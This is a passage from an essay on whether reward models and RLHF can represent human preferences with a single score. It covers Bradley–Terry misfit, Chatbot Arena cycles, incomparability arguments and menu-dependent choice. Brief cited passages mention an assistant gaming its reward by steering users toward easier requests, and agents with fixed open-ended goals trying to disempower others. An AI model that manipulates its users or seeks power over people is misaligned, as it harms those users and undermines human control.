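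Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that averaging should work when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, their views are stable, and the interface records those views without distorting them. Ghafouri and colleagues think many comparisons between clearly better and worse replies meet these conditions. The economists Nielsen and Rigotti likewise found that forced choices approximate people's tastes in simple tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that if someone picks A over B in 75 per cent of contexts, it can make sense to train on this as a weak preference.

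In one dataset, a single annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Random errors like these would average out. But there is evidence from harder judgments that inconsistency is not purely random. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. If the inconsistency were random, removing it should not have moved the average much.

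Some of this pattern may come from the scale, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

Defenders of the noise model can reply that careless raters cause the problem, or that engineers can add parameters for each rater's habits. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that extra parameters don't distinguish an answer that contains no information about values from one that depends on the question's wording. For example, one annotator gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for the same way to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. It is hard to see which rating a better noise model should treat as the error.

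### What training recovers when no score fits

Bradley–Terry training produces scores even when no set of scores fits the data exactly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out which scores it produces. For each pair of replies, the scores predict the share of raters who prefer the first. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much information is lost by using this prediction instead of the true share, and is zero when they match. Given enough data, training finds the scores with the smallest average divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

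The result is well defined even when the Bradley–Terry model is false. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) also relies on this property when it uses Bradley–Terry scores as a summary. But the result depends on which comparisons the developer collected as well as on what the raters think.

Pukdee and colleagues checked their result on two sets of artificial preferences. The first fitted the Bradley–Terry model exactly. They altered the second so that no scores could fit it exactly, but its closest-fitting scores were the same as the first set's. With both sets, the learned scores approached those closest-fitting scores. After about 131,000 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second. More data would shrink the first error towards zero, but part of the second would remain.

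They also proved that an exact score always exists if the chosen and rejected replies to each prompt are drawn independently of each other. A developer could arrange this by having a strong model write all the chosen replies and a weak model write all the rejected ones. A perfect fit can therefore come from how someone built the dataset, so it is not good evidence that anyone's values form a scale.

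The practical case for one score is strong for real votes. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) covers results from chess, tennis and other games, along with 1.49 million votes on 129 language models from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where visitors enter a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for one. A statistical test rejected the Bradley–Terry model on all eight datasets, including the Arena votes (p = 0.001).

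They then compared several methods at predicting the next result. The Elo system, used in chess, keeps one Bradley–Terry score per player and adjusts it after each game. Its average loss on the Arena votes was 0.6607, compared with 0.6611 for a method that gives each model a list of numbers and can represent cycles, and 0.6619 for a method that tracks a separate win rate for every pair. Guessing 50 per cent every time would give 0.693. So the single score did slightly better than the richer methods, although the data violated its assumptions.

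Tang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A richer method can describe more patterns, but it must estimate more numbers and makes more mistakes while learning them. With enough data and strong enough cycles, the richer methods do better. They did so on a dataset from the card game Hearthstone that covered only 27 types of deck.

### The loop test

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows how scores can give good predictions on average and still rank the options incorrectly. It starts with a test of whether any set of scores fits the votes exactly.

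The test uses log odds. If a share q of raters prefer A to B, the log odds of A over B are log(q / (1 − q)), which is positive if most raters prefer A and zero if they split evenly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds for a pair equal the difference between the two scores. Going round a loop from A to B to C and back to A, the differences cancel:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

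So if scores exist, the log odds sum to zero round every loop. The converse is also true, provided that a chain of comparisons connects every pair of replies and no vote is unanimous. We can construct the scores by giving one reply a score of 0 and adding up the log odds along a chain from each other reply back to it. Any two chains from the same reply give the same score, because otherwise going out along one and back along the other would make a loop with a sum other than zero.

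The earlier example of replies A, A+ and B fails this test. The 90 per cent vote for A+ over A gives log odds of about 2.2 and the two even splits give zero, so the log odds around the loop sum to about 2.2. Votes also fail if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, since all three log odds are then positive. But a loop can fail without such a cycle, as A, A+ and B show.

### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

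Xing gives an example in which most raters choose the better reply in every pair, but the fitted scores still put the replies in the wrong order. The three replies have true values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. B and C are nearly identical except that C contains an obvious mistake, so raters notice the difference at once. A is the best reply, but its different structure makes it harder to compare with the other two. The table uses one of the cases Xing considers, in which the log odds of choosing the better reply are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C, and each pair is equally common in the data.

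| Comparison | Share of raters who prefer the first | Share predicted by the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks above A. The log odds around the loop (A over B, B over C, C over A) sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. To make them sum to zero, the fit has to reduce A's lead over B, reduce B's lead over C and increase A's lead over C. A's lead over B is so small that this adjustment reverses it.

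Tang and colleagues prove that when every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank items by their average win rate. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. B wins 40 per cent against A and 88 per cent against C, an average of 64 per cent. B ranks first because it beats C, a weak reply, by a wide margin.

If raters had compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, and voted in the same proportions, the fit would have ranked A first. So the ranking can depend on how often the developer has raters compare each pair, even if their judgments don't change. Tang and colleagues show that comparing some pairs more often than others can cause errors even in easier cases, where the stronger player does at least as well as the weaker one against every opponent.

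How much this matters depends on why A's majority over B is so small. If A is only slightly better than B, ranking them the wrong way round does little harm. But in the example, A is as far above B in value as B is above C, and the vote is close only because the difference between A and B is hard to notice.

### Value, attention and habit

Xing describes each comparison with the formula

log odds = default + attention × difference in value.

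The difference in value is the difference the rater would find after considering everything relevant. Attention is zero if the rater notices none of that difference, and it increases as the difference becomes easier to notice. The default is any habit that pushes the choice one way regardless of value, such as picking the longer reply. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the learned scores are the true values multiplied by a constant, so their order is correct. When attention varies between pairs, the loops generally stop summing to zero.

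Votes reveal only the combined effect of value, attention and defaults. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, so the log odds are 0.4. A could be better by 0.4 points, with attention of 1 and no default. A could also be better by 4 points, with attention of only 0.1. Or B could be better by 1 point, with attention of 1 and a default of 1.4 in A's favour. All three cases would produce the same vote share, however many people voted. Xing proves that for any values assigned to the replies, some set of defaults reproduces every vote share exactly. A larger reward model can't solve this problem, because the labels don't contain the information needed to tell these cases apart.

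If we assume there are no defaults, majorities point towards the better reply, but we still can't tell how much better it is, because a large difference that few people notice produces the same split as a small one that everyone sees. A fluent answer with a subtle error may therefore score about the same as a correct one. Halving attention also roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to find out which reply is better, and if attention is zero, no number of votes is enough.

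Some habits pass the loop test. If familiar formatting gives each reply its own fixed amount of extra appeal, the default for each pair is the difference between the two replies' extra appeal, and these differences sum to zero around every loop. The scores then fit the votes perfectly but measure a mix of value and formatting.

Xing's model shows that votes can fail the loop test even if every reply has a definite value, so a failed test does not prove that values lack a single scale. But the model assumes, without testing it, that careful thought would give every reply a number, so it does not settle the debate about completeness.

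Response times might help separate the explanations. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time for a single choice revealed a little about the size of the difference, while the choice itself revealed almost nothing. But the experimenters varied the size of the difference, not how hard it was to find, so a slow answer about two chatbot replies might mean that they are nearly equal or that the rater is struggling to find an important difference.

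### Loops in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing analysed 57,477 Chatbot Arena battles between 64 language models to see how badly real votes fail the loop test. Xing excluded ties (31 per cent of all battles) and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest group of models connected by the remaining pairs. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

The analysis splits the variation in the log odds into a part that single scores can represent and a cyclic part that they cannot. The cyclic part made up 4.2 per cent of the variation. Some cyclic variation would arise by chance, because each pair has a limited number of votes. Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, keeping the number of votes for each pair the same. The cyclic share in these simulations averaged 2.5 per cent and rarely reached 4.2 per cent (p = 0.008).

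The misfit is real but small. Replacing the observed vote shares with the best single scores loses 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, where a fair coin flip is 1 bit. That is about the loss from predicting an even split when the true split is 53 to 47. Correcting for sampling noise reduces the loss to about 0.0013 bits. This is the best evidence here that one score is an adequate summary, and it agrees with the finding by Tang and colleagues that richer methods predicted Arena votes no better.

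The evidence for cycles also depends on how one treats ties. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value rose to 0.06. Neither approach provides much evidence about completeness, because excluding ties removes many of the votes in which people declined to rank two replies, and counting ties as half wins treats them all as indifference.

The results also don't show that limited attention caused the cycles. The votes pool many people and many prompts, and pooling can create a cyclic part even if each person's choices fit a single scale perfectly. Suppose half the voters choose according to scores of 4 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, and the other half score all three equally. Together they prefer A to B, and B to C, 69 per cent of the time each. A single scale would then predict that they prefer A to C 83 per cent of the time, but they do so only 74 per cent of the time.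 Xing found the largest excess of cycles on coding prompts and none on mathematical ones. This difference might reflect how hard the replies are to evaluate, but there were too few votes of each kind to be sure.

Even a small average misfit can reverse a ranking. If the example with A, B and C is scaled down until its loss is 0.0034 bits, 52 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 52 per cent prefer A to C and 60 per cent prefer B to C. The fit still ranks B first. Votes this close are fairly common. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that 17.6 per cent of Arena model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes split 60 to 40 or closer. By Lee's formula, a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 56 to 44 split requires about 730 votes. Many close rankings would therefore be uncertain even if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly true.

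For a public ranking of chatbots, swapping two models that voters like almost equally is a minor error. A similar error could be more serious in a reward model used for training, because a near-even vote between two replies may hide a difference that raters would care about if they noticed it. The 0.0034 bits measure how closely the scores match the votes, so they don't measure how often this happens. Models that allow cycles could match the votes more closely, but they would be trained on the same judgments.

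## The case that some outcomes cannot be ranked

The case for approximation depends on the assumption that raters with enough time and attention could rank any two replies. A score is then an estimate of the ranking they would reach. Many philosophers think that some outcomes cannot be ranked against each other. If they are right, better raters and more data would not make it possible to rank those outcomes.

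### Incommensurable values and incomparable outcomes

The Pythagoreans discovered that no unit fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal. Such lengths are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure, but the diagonal is still longer than the side. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends reserving the term for values that share no unit. Pleasure and fairness are an example, because nobody can say that fairness is worth 20 units more than pleasure.

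Outcomes that involve incommensurable values may still be comparable. The forum post *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* gives the example of someone asking a chatbot how to build a bomb. Complying is more helpful and refusing is less harmful. No common unit measures helpfulness and harm, but refusing is clearly better for humanity.

The idea that some outcomes are incomparable is more radical. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and they don't seem equally good. Raz called such careers incommensurable. Many writers use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, so it isn't always clear which idea they are defending.

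Refusing to trade one thing for another doesn't show that the two are incomparable. Raz thinks companionship and money are incomparable, and he discusses people who would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Chang points out that incomparability is symmetric, while these attitudes aren't. Someone who would never sell a friendship might gladly pay for one, which looks more like ranking friendship above money. A developer who thinks no gain in helpfulness could justify giving out a bomb recipe is also ranking the two replies, and could express that ranking with a list of numbers in order of priority.

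Chang also argues that every comparison must be made in some respect. Mozart can't simply be better than Michelangelo, but he could be more creative or better at chess. This makes "Which reply is better?" an incomplete question for raters. The forum post recommends asking which reply is better for humanity, instead of training separate models for helpfulness and harmfulness and combining their scores. Asking a single overall question removes the need to put the two scores in a common unit, but a rater may still have no answer to it.

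### The small-improvement argument

The earlier replies illustrate the main argument for incomparable outcomes. Reply A was helpful but unsafe, B was safer but less helpful, and A+ was a slightly more helpful version of A. Suppose neither A nor B is better than the other, and A+ is better than A but not better than B. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B. Since it isn't, A and B are not equally good, and because neither is better than the other, they are incomparable.

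Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, named this the small-improvement argument. She credits it to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who published a version about preferences in 1974, and to Raz, who applied it to judgments of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry traces it to a 1958 paper by Luce, who attributed it to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. In Chang's example, neither a career in corporate law nor one in philosophy seems better than the other. Another $1,000 a year would improve the legal career but wouldn't necessarily make it better than the philosophical one.

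The reasoning is valid, so a critic must either reject a premise or dispute what follows from the conclusion.

### Not knowing which is better

Perhaps one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, but people can't tell. Comparing very different things is hard, so someone who judges that neither is better may be mistaken.

Chang replies with a case where ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Someone tries a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant jasmine tea would taste better than the first one, but still not better than the coffee. The question is which drink tastes better to that person, so it is hard to see what fact they could be missing. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to her that the memory of one drink might fade while the person tastes the other, so Chang adds a second example, in which someone looks at two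 dresses side by side.

Chang thinks the same can happen with less personal judgments. Suppose an appointments committee has to decide which of two philosophers has shown more talent in her work. The members read everything, consult experts and argue at length, and they conclude that neither has shown more. She says the members have positive evidence for this conclusion, and that anyone who thinks they are wrong should explain why careful people so often make the same mistake.

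Her most general version doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of a particular pair. It assumes that adding one dollar to the legal salary can't turn the legal career from worse than the philosophical one into better. Suppose the salary starts low enough to make the legal career worse and rises until that career is better. Given the assumption, there must be a salary in between at which neither career is better. If the careers were equally good at that salary, 50 cents more would make the legal career better and 50 cents less would make it worse. One dollar would then make the difference, which contradicts the assumption, so the careers can't be equally good.

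Someone who believes in a hidden ranking can deny the assumption and say that a legal career becomes better than one in philosophy at some exact salary, which nobody knows. This is consistent, though hard to believe. The drinks example is more convincing evidence that ignorance doesn't explain every case. But taste is an easy case for Chang, because the drinker is the authority on it. When raters can't choose between two medical answers, they may well be missing facts about the patient or the treatment that would settle the matter.

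If ignorance is the explanation, a developer can keep a single score. Suppose the developer thinks the correct weight on helpfulness is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. Averaging the scores under the two weights gives 5.5 for both A and B, and 5.75 for A+. So A+ beats B, and even a tiny improvement would break the tie. Because a correct weight exists, the developer can also spend money on expert raters or further research to find it.

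### Vague comparisons

The philosopher John Broome thinks that apparent incomparability is really vagueness. Some people are clearly bald, others clearly aren't, and for those in between it may be neither true nor false that they are bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better than the musical one. The small-improvement argument assumes it is false that either career is better, and Broome rejects that assumption.

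Broome also argues that vagueness and incomparability can't coexist. Suppose the lawyer's salary starts so low that the musical career is clearly better, and rises a dollar at a time until the legal career is clearly better. If the careers were incomparable over some range in the middle, the upper end of that range would presumably be vague. At a salary in this vague zone, it would be false that the musical career is better, and neither true nor false that the legal career is. But under Broome's collapsing principle, if it is false that one option is better and not false that the other is, then the other is better. The legal career would therefore be better throughout the zone, so the incomparable range would have to end at an exact dollar. Broome finds that unbelievable and concludes that it is vague which career is better across the whole middle range. However, several philosophers have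 published counterexamples to the collapsing principle, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, these weaken his argument.

A developer who accepts Broome's view still needs a multi-utility representation to describe the values accurately, with one weight on helpfulness for each acceptable way of making "better" precise. But if the problem is only vagueness, the developer may reasonably pick one weight, much as a legislature picks 18 as the age of adulthood because the law needs an exact line, even though several nearby ages would have been just as defensible. The resulting score for A or B then reflects the developer's decision, and raters could not have said which weight was correct.

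### A fourth relation

Chang accepts the premises of the small-improvement argument but holds that the two careers can be compared. She thinks that "better", "worse" and "equally good" leave out a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. Decision theorists would still call such careers incomparable, but Chang uses that word only when no positive relation holds.

Chang argues for the fourth relation by supposing that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they weren't equally creative. She then imagines a long line of sculptors, from Michelangelo down to a terrible one called Talentlessi, in which each is slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang finds it implausible that a slight change in one respect could make two very different artists incomparable if they were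 comparable before. So Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, and with each one after that, up to Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, there must be another.

Chang admits that small changes sometimes matter in this way. Suppose we call one state better than another only if somebody is better off and nobody is worse off. If two people have welfare levels of (10, 9) in one state and (9, 10) in another, the states are incomparable. Raising the 9 in the second state to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9). Her argument therefore applies only where people can balance one consideration against another. A developer who ranks replies by dominance alone does no balancing, so A and B would be incomparable even in Chang's narrower sense.

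The chaining argument also resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, although removing enough grains clearly does. Chang replies that "comparable", unlike a vague word like "bald", doesn't seem to come in degrees. In *Heaps and Chains* (2014), Elson argues that her defence covers only one of two ways in which vagueness could undermine the argument. In *Parity, Incomparability and Rationally Justified Choice* (2009), Martijn Boot thinks the small-improvement argument supports plain incomparability, as Raz believed. The case that a fourth relation exists is therefore weaker than the case that sometimes none of the usual three holds.

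If Chang is right, a single score can't represent the fourth relation, parity, and giving each reply a range of scores doesn't work either. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, A scores between 4.8 and 6.2, A+ between 5.0 and 6.5, and B between 5.0 and 6.0. If a reply ranks higher only when its whole range lies above the other's, A+ doesn't even rank above A. In *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005), Chang argues on more general grounds that ranges are incompatible with parity.

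The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defines these relations in a way that is easier to turn into mathematics. On his account, X is better than Y if preferring X is rationally required, and the two are on a par if either preference is rationally permissible. A developer could then keep a set of permissible rankings and treat one reply as better than another only when every ranking in the set places it higher.

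Parity would also change how a machine should handle a hard choice. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, says that if options are uncertain, incomparable or only vaguely ranked, nothing about how they compare rules out flipping a coin. She thinks a coin flip is never acceptable when options are on a par, as becoming a physician or an architect might be. She concludes that AI systems should recognise these choices and involve a person, who can create a reason to stick with one option by committing to it. But people may dislike choosing a career by coin flip simply because a career matters so much, so their reluctance is only weak evidence that parity is a fourth relation.

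### Utility without completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness themselves. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, they granted that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither say which of two alternatives they prefer nor call them equally desirable. They expected a theory without completeness to need a utility with many dimensions, but they didn't develop such a theory.

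Aumann took up the problem in 1962. He dropped completeness, kept versions of the other axioms, and proved that some utility function u still satisfies

if p is better than q, then u(p) > u(q),

where u(p) is the expected utility of lottery p. However, u(p) can be greater than u(q) even when p and q are incomparable. In the example of the three replies, weights of 0.30 and 0.70 on helpfulness both rank A+ above A, but the first puts B at the top and the second puts it at the bottom.

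Aumann's theorem provides some support for using a single score. An agent that maximises such a score never chooses an option that the preferences rank below another available one. But it also treats some options as better than others when the preferences don't rank them, and it does so the same way every time.

In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a theorem that works in both directions. A preference relation over lotteries is transitive, continuous and consistent with lottery independence if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

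p ≽ q exactly when the expected utility of p is at least that of q for every u in U.

(Every lottery must also be at least as good as itself, and continuity here means that a ranking that holds throughout a converging sequence of lotteries also holds at the limit.) This is a multi-utility representation, and the condition on the right is the unanimity rule. If p and q have the same expected utility under every function, they are equally good. If p's expected utility is at least as high as q's under every function and strictly higher under some, p is better. If p's is higher under some functions and q's is higher under others, the lotteries are incomparable.

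With a finite number of outcomes, the proof can be pictured geometrically. We can describe any change from one lottery to another by how much probability it adds to or takes from each outcome. Lottery independence implies that whether a change is an improvement doesn't depend on the starting lottery, and that combining two improvements gives another improvement. If we draw all the improvements as arrows from one point, they therefore form a cone, and continuity means that the cone includes its boundary. Any such cone is the overlap of a collection of half-spaces. Each half-space corresponds to a utility function, because it contains exactly the changes that don't lower that function's expected value. A change is therefore an improvement exactly when it doesn't lower the expected value of any of these utility functions.

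With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the three replies score as follows.

| Weight on helpfulness | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.80 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.50 | 5.50 | 5.75 | 5.50 |
| 0.60 | 6.20 | 6.50 | 5.00 |

A+ is better than A because it scores 0.2 to 0.3 points higher at every weight in the range. B is incomparable with each of them because it scores higher than both at a weight of 0.4 and lower than both at 0.6. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. The developer only needs to check the two extreme weights, because each score changes in a straight line between them.

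A larger improvement can still put A above B. If A's safety rating rose from 2 to 5, A would score 6.6 at a weight of 0.4 and 7.4 at 0.6, beating B at both. The range of weights also determines how many pairs the developer leaves unranked. A single weight ranks every pair, while the full range from 0 to 1 ranks one reply above another only when the first dominates the second. With weights from 0.49 to 0.6, A+ beats B, but A and B remain incomparable.

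The unanimity rule does not determine what an agent should do when the functions disagree. Amartya Sen suggests choosing any option that is not worse than any other available option, which allows either A+ or B but rules out A when A+ is available. An agent that repeatedly chooses this way faces the money-pump problem, which it can avoid by remembering what it has turned down.

### Incomplete values in AI systems

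*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to AI, with examples such as someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A reward function has to rank one life above the other or score them equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore say that utility functions can at best approximate people's preferences, and they cite experiments suggesting that real preferences are sometimes incomplete.

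They are particularly concerned about systems that advise or influence people. A system with a complete ranking of careers or forms of society might keep steering people towards whichever it ranks highest, even though they had not yet formed a preference. Aumann's single utility function carries this danger because each recommendation would be consistent with what the person already prefers, but thousands of such recommendations could push a whole population in a direction that nobody had chosen.

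Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe human decisions in three stages. People first evaluate the options by separate standards, such as honesty or beauty. They then try to combine these evaluations into an overall ranking, which may leave some pairs unranked. Last, they decide what to do, whether or not they have a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that reward functions have the advantage of being compact. A list of all the comparisons someone accepts would be enormous and would give little guidance in a new situation.

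Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose assistant could have complete preferences within a task but not between tasks. An assistant that receives a reward for each request it completes, and tries to maximise the total, has an incentive to persuade its user to make easier requests. If it instead regarded outcomes with different series of requests as incomparable, it could still try to do each task well, but it would have no reason to prefer one series to another. They say that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

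In his 2025 article *Apples and Oranges*, legal scholar Allan McCay argues that incommensurability may slow the automation of work such as law, where people must weigh justice against efficiency or rights against risk. He says a system that excelled at other tasks but couldn't handle these choices rationally would be only "super-ish" and not truly superintelligent. He also thinks alignment becomes harder if an agent must choose between outcomes it can't compare on a shared scale.

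McCay's argument depends on what it means to handle such a choice well. If two legal outcomes are truly incomparable, a human judge can't find the better one either, so this failure isn't peculiar to machines. In 2026 he accepted that models may improve, and he called for an incommensurability benchmark to measure their progress. Since neither of two incomparable options can be marked correct, such a benchmark could check whether a model detects that it has no basis for ranking them, for example by testing whether a trivial improvement to one option changes the model's verdict.

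### Conflicting principles about populations

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion from population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. He uses a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about four principles that each seem reasonable. The table gives an example in which a welfare level of 100 means an excellent life and 1 means a life barely worth living.

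| World | Population | Comparison with the world above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A million people at 100 | |
| 2 | The same million at 101, and a huge number of extra people at 1 | Not worse, because the original people gain and the extra lives are worth living |
| 3 | As many people as in world 2, all at 2 | At least as good, because equality and the gain to the many outweigh the loss to the few |
| 4 | The same number of people, all at 3 | Better, because everyone gains |

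Under the fourth principle, world 1 is at least as good as world 4, because some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. With completeness, "not worse" means "at least as good", so the comparisons form a loop. World 4 is better than world 3, which is at least as good as world 2, which is at least as good as world 1, which is at least as good as world 4. Therefore, no reward function can satisfy all four principles.

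Eckersley proposes leaving some of the comparisons open, and he proves that leaving only one open is never enough. If the developer leaves open only the comparison between worlds 1 and 4, the other comparisons in the table still imply by transitivity that world 4 is better, so the developer must leave at least one of those open too.

A developer could instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every such ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore has at least a 25 per cent chance of being violated. With n principles in a loop, at least one has a chance of 1/n or more.

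Learning the reward from people doesn't remove the conflict, because the same principles influence how supervisors judge pairs of outcomes. Eckersley doesn't think an exchange rate between total and average welfare would help either, because a rate that seems sensible for today's population might give average welfare almost no influence if the population became much larger. He recommends that AI systems in high-stakes settings always be uncertain about the best action in some cases. When such a system has no clear answer, it could ask a person, wait or look for an option that is clearly better. He also conjectures that powerful agents with completely certain, open-ended goals would almost always try to disempower others.

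The theorem doesn't prove that any two worlds are incomparable, since one of the principles might be false. The philosopher Michael Huemer, for instance, defends the view that enough lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build any such answer into a machine while people disagree so widely. This is a good reason for caution, but it supports uncertainty about the correct ranking at least as well as incomparability. An incomplete ranking also fails to satisfy all the principles. The fourth requires world 1 to be at least as good as world 4, and it isn't if the two are incomparable.

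### Everyday trade-offs

All these arguments face the objection that people trade off supposedly incomparable goods every day, and that if officials can do this with lives, a developer can do it with helpfulness and safety. The US Environmental Protection Agency puts a monetary value on preventing a death, based on what people will pay to reduce their own risks. If people will pay $1,000 each to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the implied value is $10 million. Britain's National Health Service compares treatments by the years of life they add, adjusted for the quality of those years.

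The objection shows that very different goods are often comparable. A chatbot reply that prevents a poisoning is better than a slightly more polite one that doesn't, and we can see this without a theory of value. Believers in incomparability can accept this, because they claim only that some pairs can't be ranked. Chang likewise accepts that Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi.

An official price also does not show that a ranking existed before someone set the price. Suppose a health service pays for treatments that cost up to £30,000 per year of healthy life. It will fund a treatment at £29,999 and reject the same treatment at £30,001. Few people would say that the extra £2 changed which use of the money was better. The service needs an exact limit to treat patients consistently and keep to its budget, but it could have defended a somewhat higher or lower one. Chang notes that Aristotle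 similarly thought that money could not truly measure all goods but might do so well enough for practical purposes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people usually agree to put their values on one scale for a particular purpose, and may refuse to do so in general. An official can use one price per year of healthy life to choose between drugs without believing that it also determines how much to spend on rescuing a trapped miner. Similarly, a developer can defend a single score for a tool with a narrow job, such as sorting insurance claims, if the people responsible have agreed on the trade-offs. One fixed set of trade-offs is much harder to defend for a general-purpose chatbot, which may answer a tax question in one conversation and advise someone on whether to emigrate in the next.

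## The case that an option's value depends on the alternatives

A person who can rank every pair of options on every menu satisfies completeness, but still violates menu independence if the ranking of a pair changes with the menu. Economists usually treat conditions such as alpha as tests of consistency that they can apply to a record of someone's choices without knowing the reasons for them. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called this idea "essentially confused", arguing that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's goals, values or social norms.

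### The last apple and the invitation to tea

A dinner guest who can take the last apple in the fruit basket politely goes without, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. So the guest chooses a particular apple from the longer menu but goes without when offered the shorter one, although that apple is on both. This breaks alpha but not beta, which applies only when someone would be willing to take either of two options from the shorter menu. No fixed scores can reproduce the guest's behaviour, because the apple would have to score both higher and lower than going without.

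In Sen's other example, a person accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The person chooses to stay at home when the menu is longer but rejects that option when it is shorter, so this example also breaks alpha and not beta.

Neither person seems irrational, but they have different reasons for switching. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, separate the two reasons by asking whether the chooser's concern can be explained without mentioning the menu. The person invited to tea wants to avoid drug users, which has nothing to do with menus, and the offer of cocaine is just evidence about the host. The guest choosing fruit follows a rule against taking the last one of its kind, and nobody can apply that rule without knowing what else is in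 the basket.

A fixed ranking of outcomes can explain the choice about tea, as Bossert and Suzumura (2008) show in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. The person likes tea in a cocaine-free home best, then staying at home, then tea in a home where people use cocaine. Suppose these outcomes have utilities of 10, 6 and 0, and the person initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the host uses cocaine. Accepting tea then has an expected utility of 9, compared with 6 for staying at home. The offer of cocaine raises that chance to 100 per cent, which reduces the expected utility of accepting tea to 0 without changing the utility of any outcome.

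Raters can react to chatbot replies in the same way. Suppose a rater approves of a reply that recommends a dose of medicine, until they see another reply warning that this dose is dangerous for children. The first reply was just as dangerous before the rater saw the warning, so it should get the same reward whether or not the warning appears beside it. In cases like this, the developer can keep assuming menu independence but has a reason to think about which replies raters see together.

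The apple is a better example of value that depends on the menu, because the guest learns nothing about the first apple from the second. Standards of fairness can also depend on the menu. The decision theorists Luce and Raiffa imagined an arbitrator who considers how far each party falls short of the most they could have received. Suppose two people are dividing £100 and the arbitrator gives them £50 each, half of each person's maximum. A new rule then caps the first person's share at £50. An equal split is still possible, but it would now give the first person their maximum and the second person only half of theirs. An arbitrator who wants both to get the same proportion of their maximum would switch to £33.33 and £66.67, which is two-thirds for each. Some people will reject this standard, but it is coherent.

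In his 1997 article *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen added that people can care about who makes the choice. A guest at a garden party might be delighted if the host led them to the most comfortable chair, but unwilling to rush for it themselves. A reward that depends only on where everyone sits would be the same whether the guest was led to the chair or rushed for it.

### Treating the last apple as a different outcome

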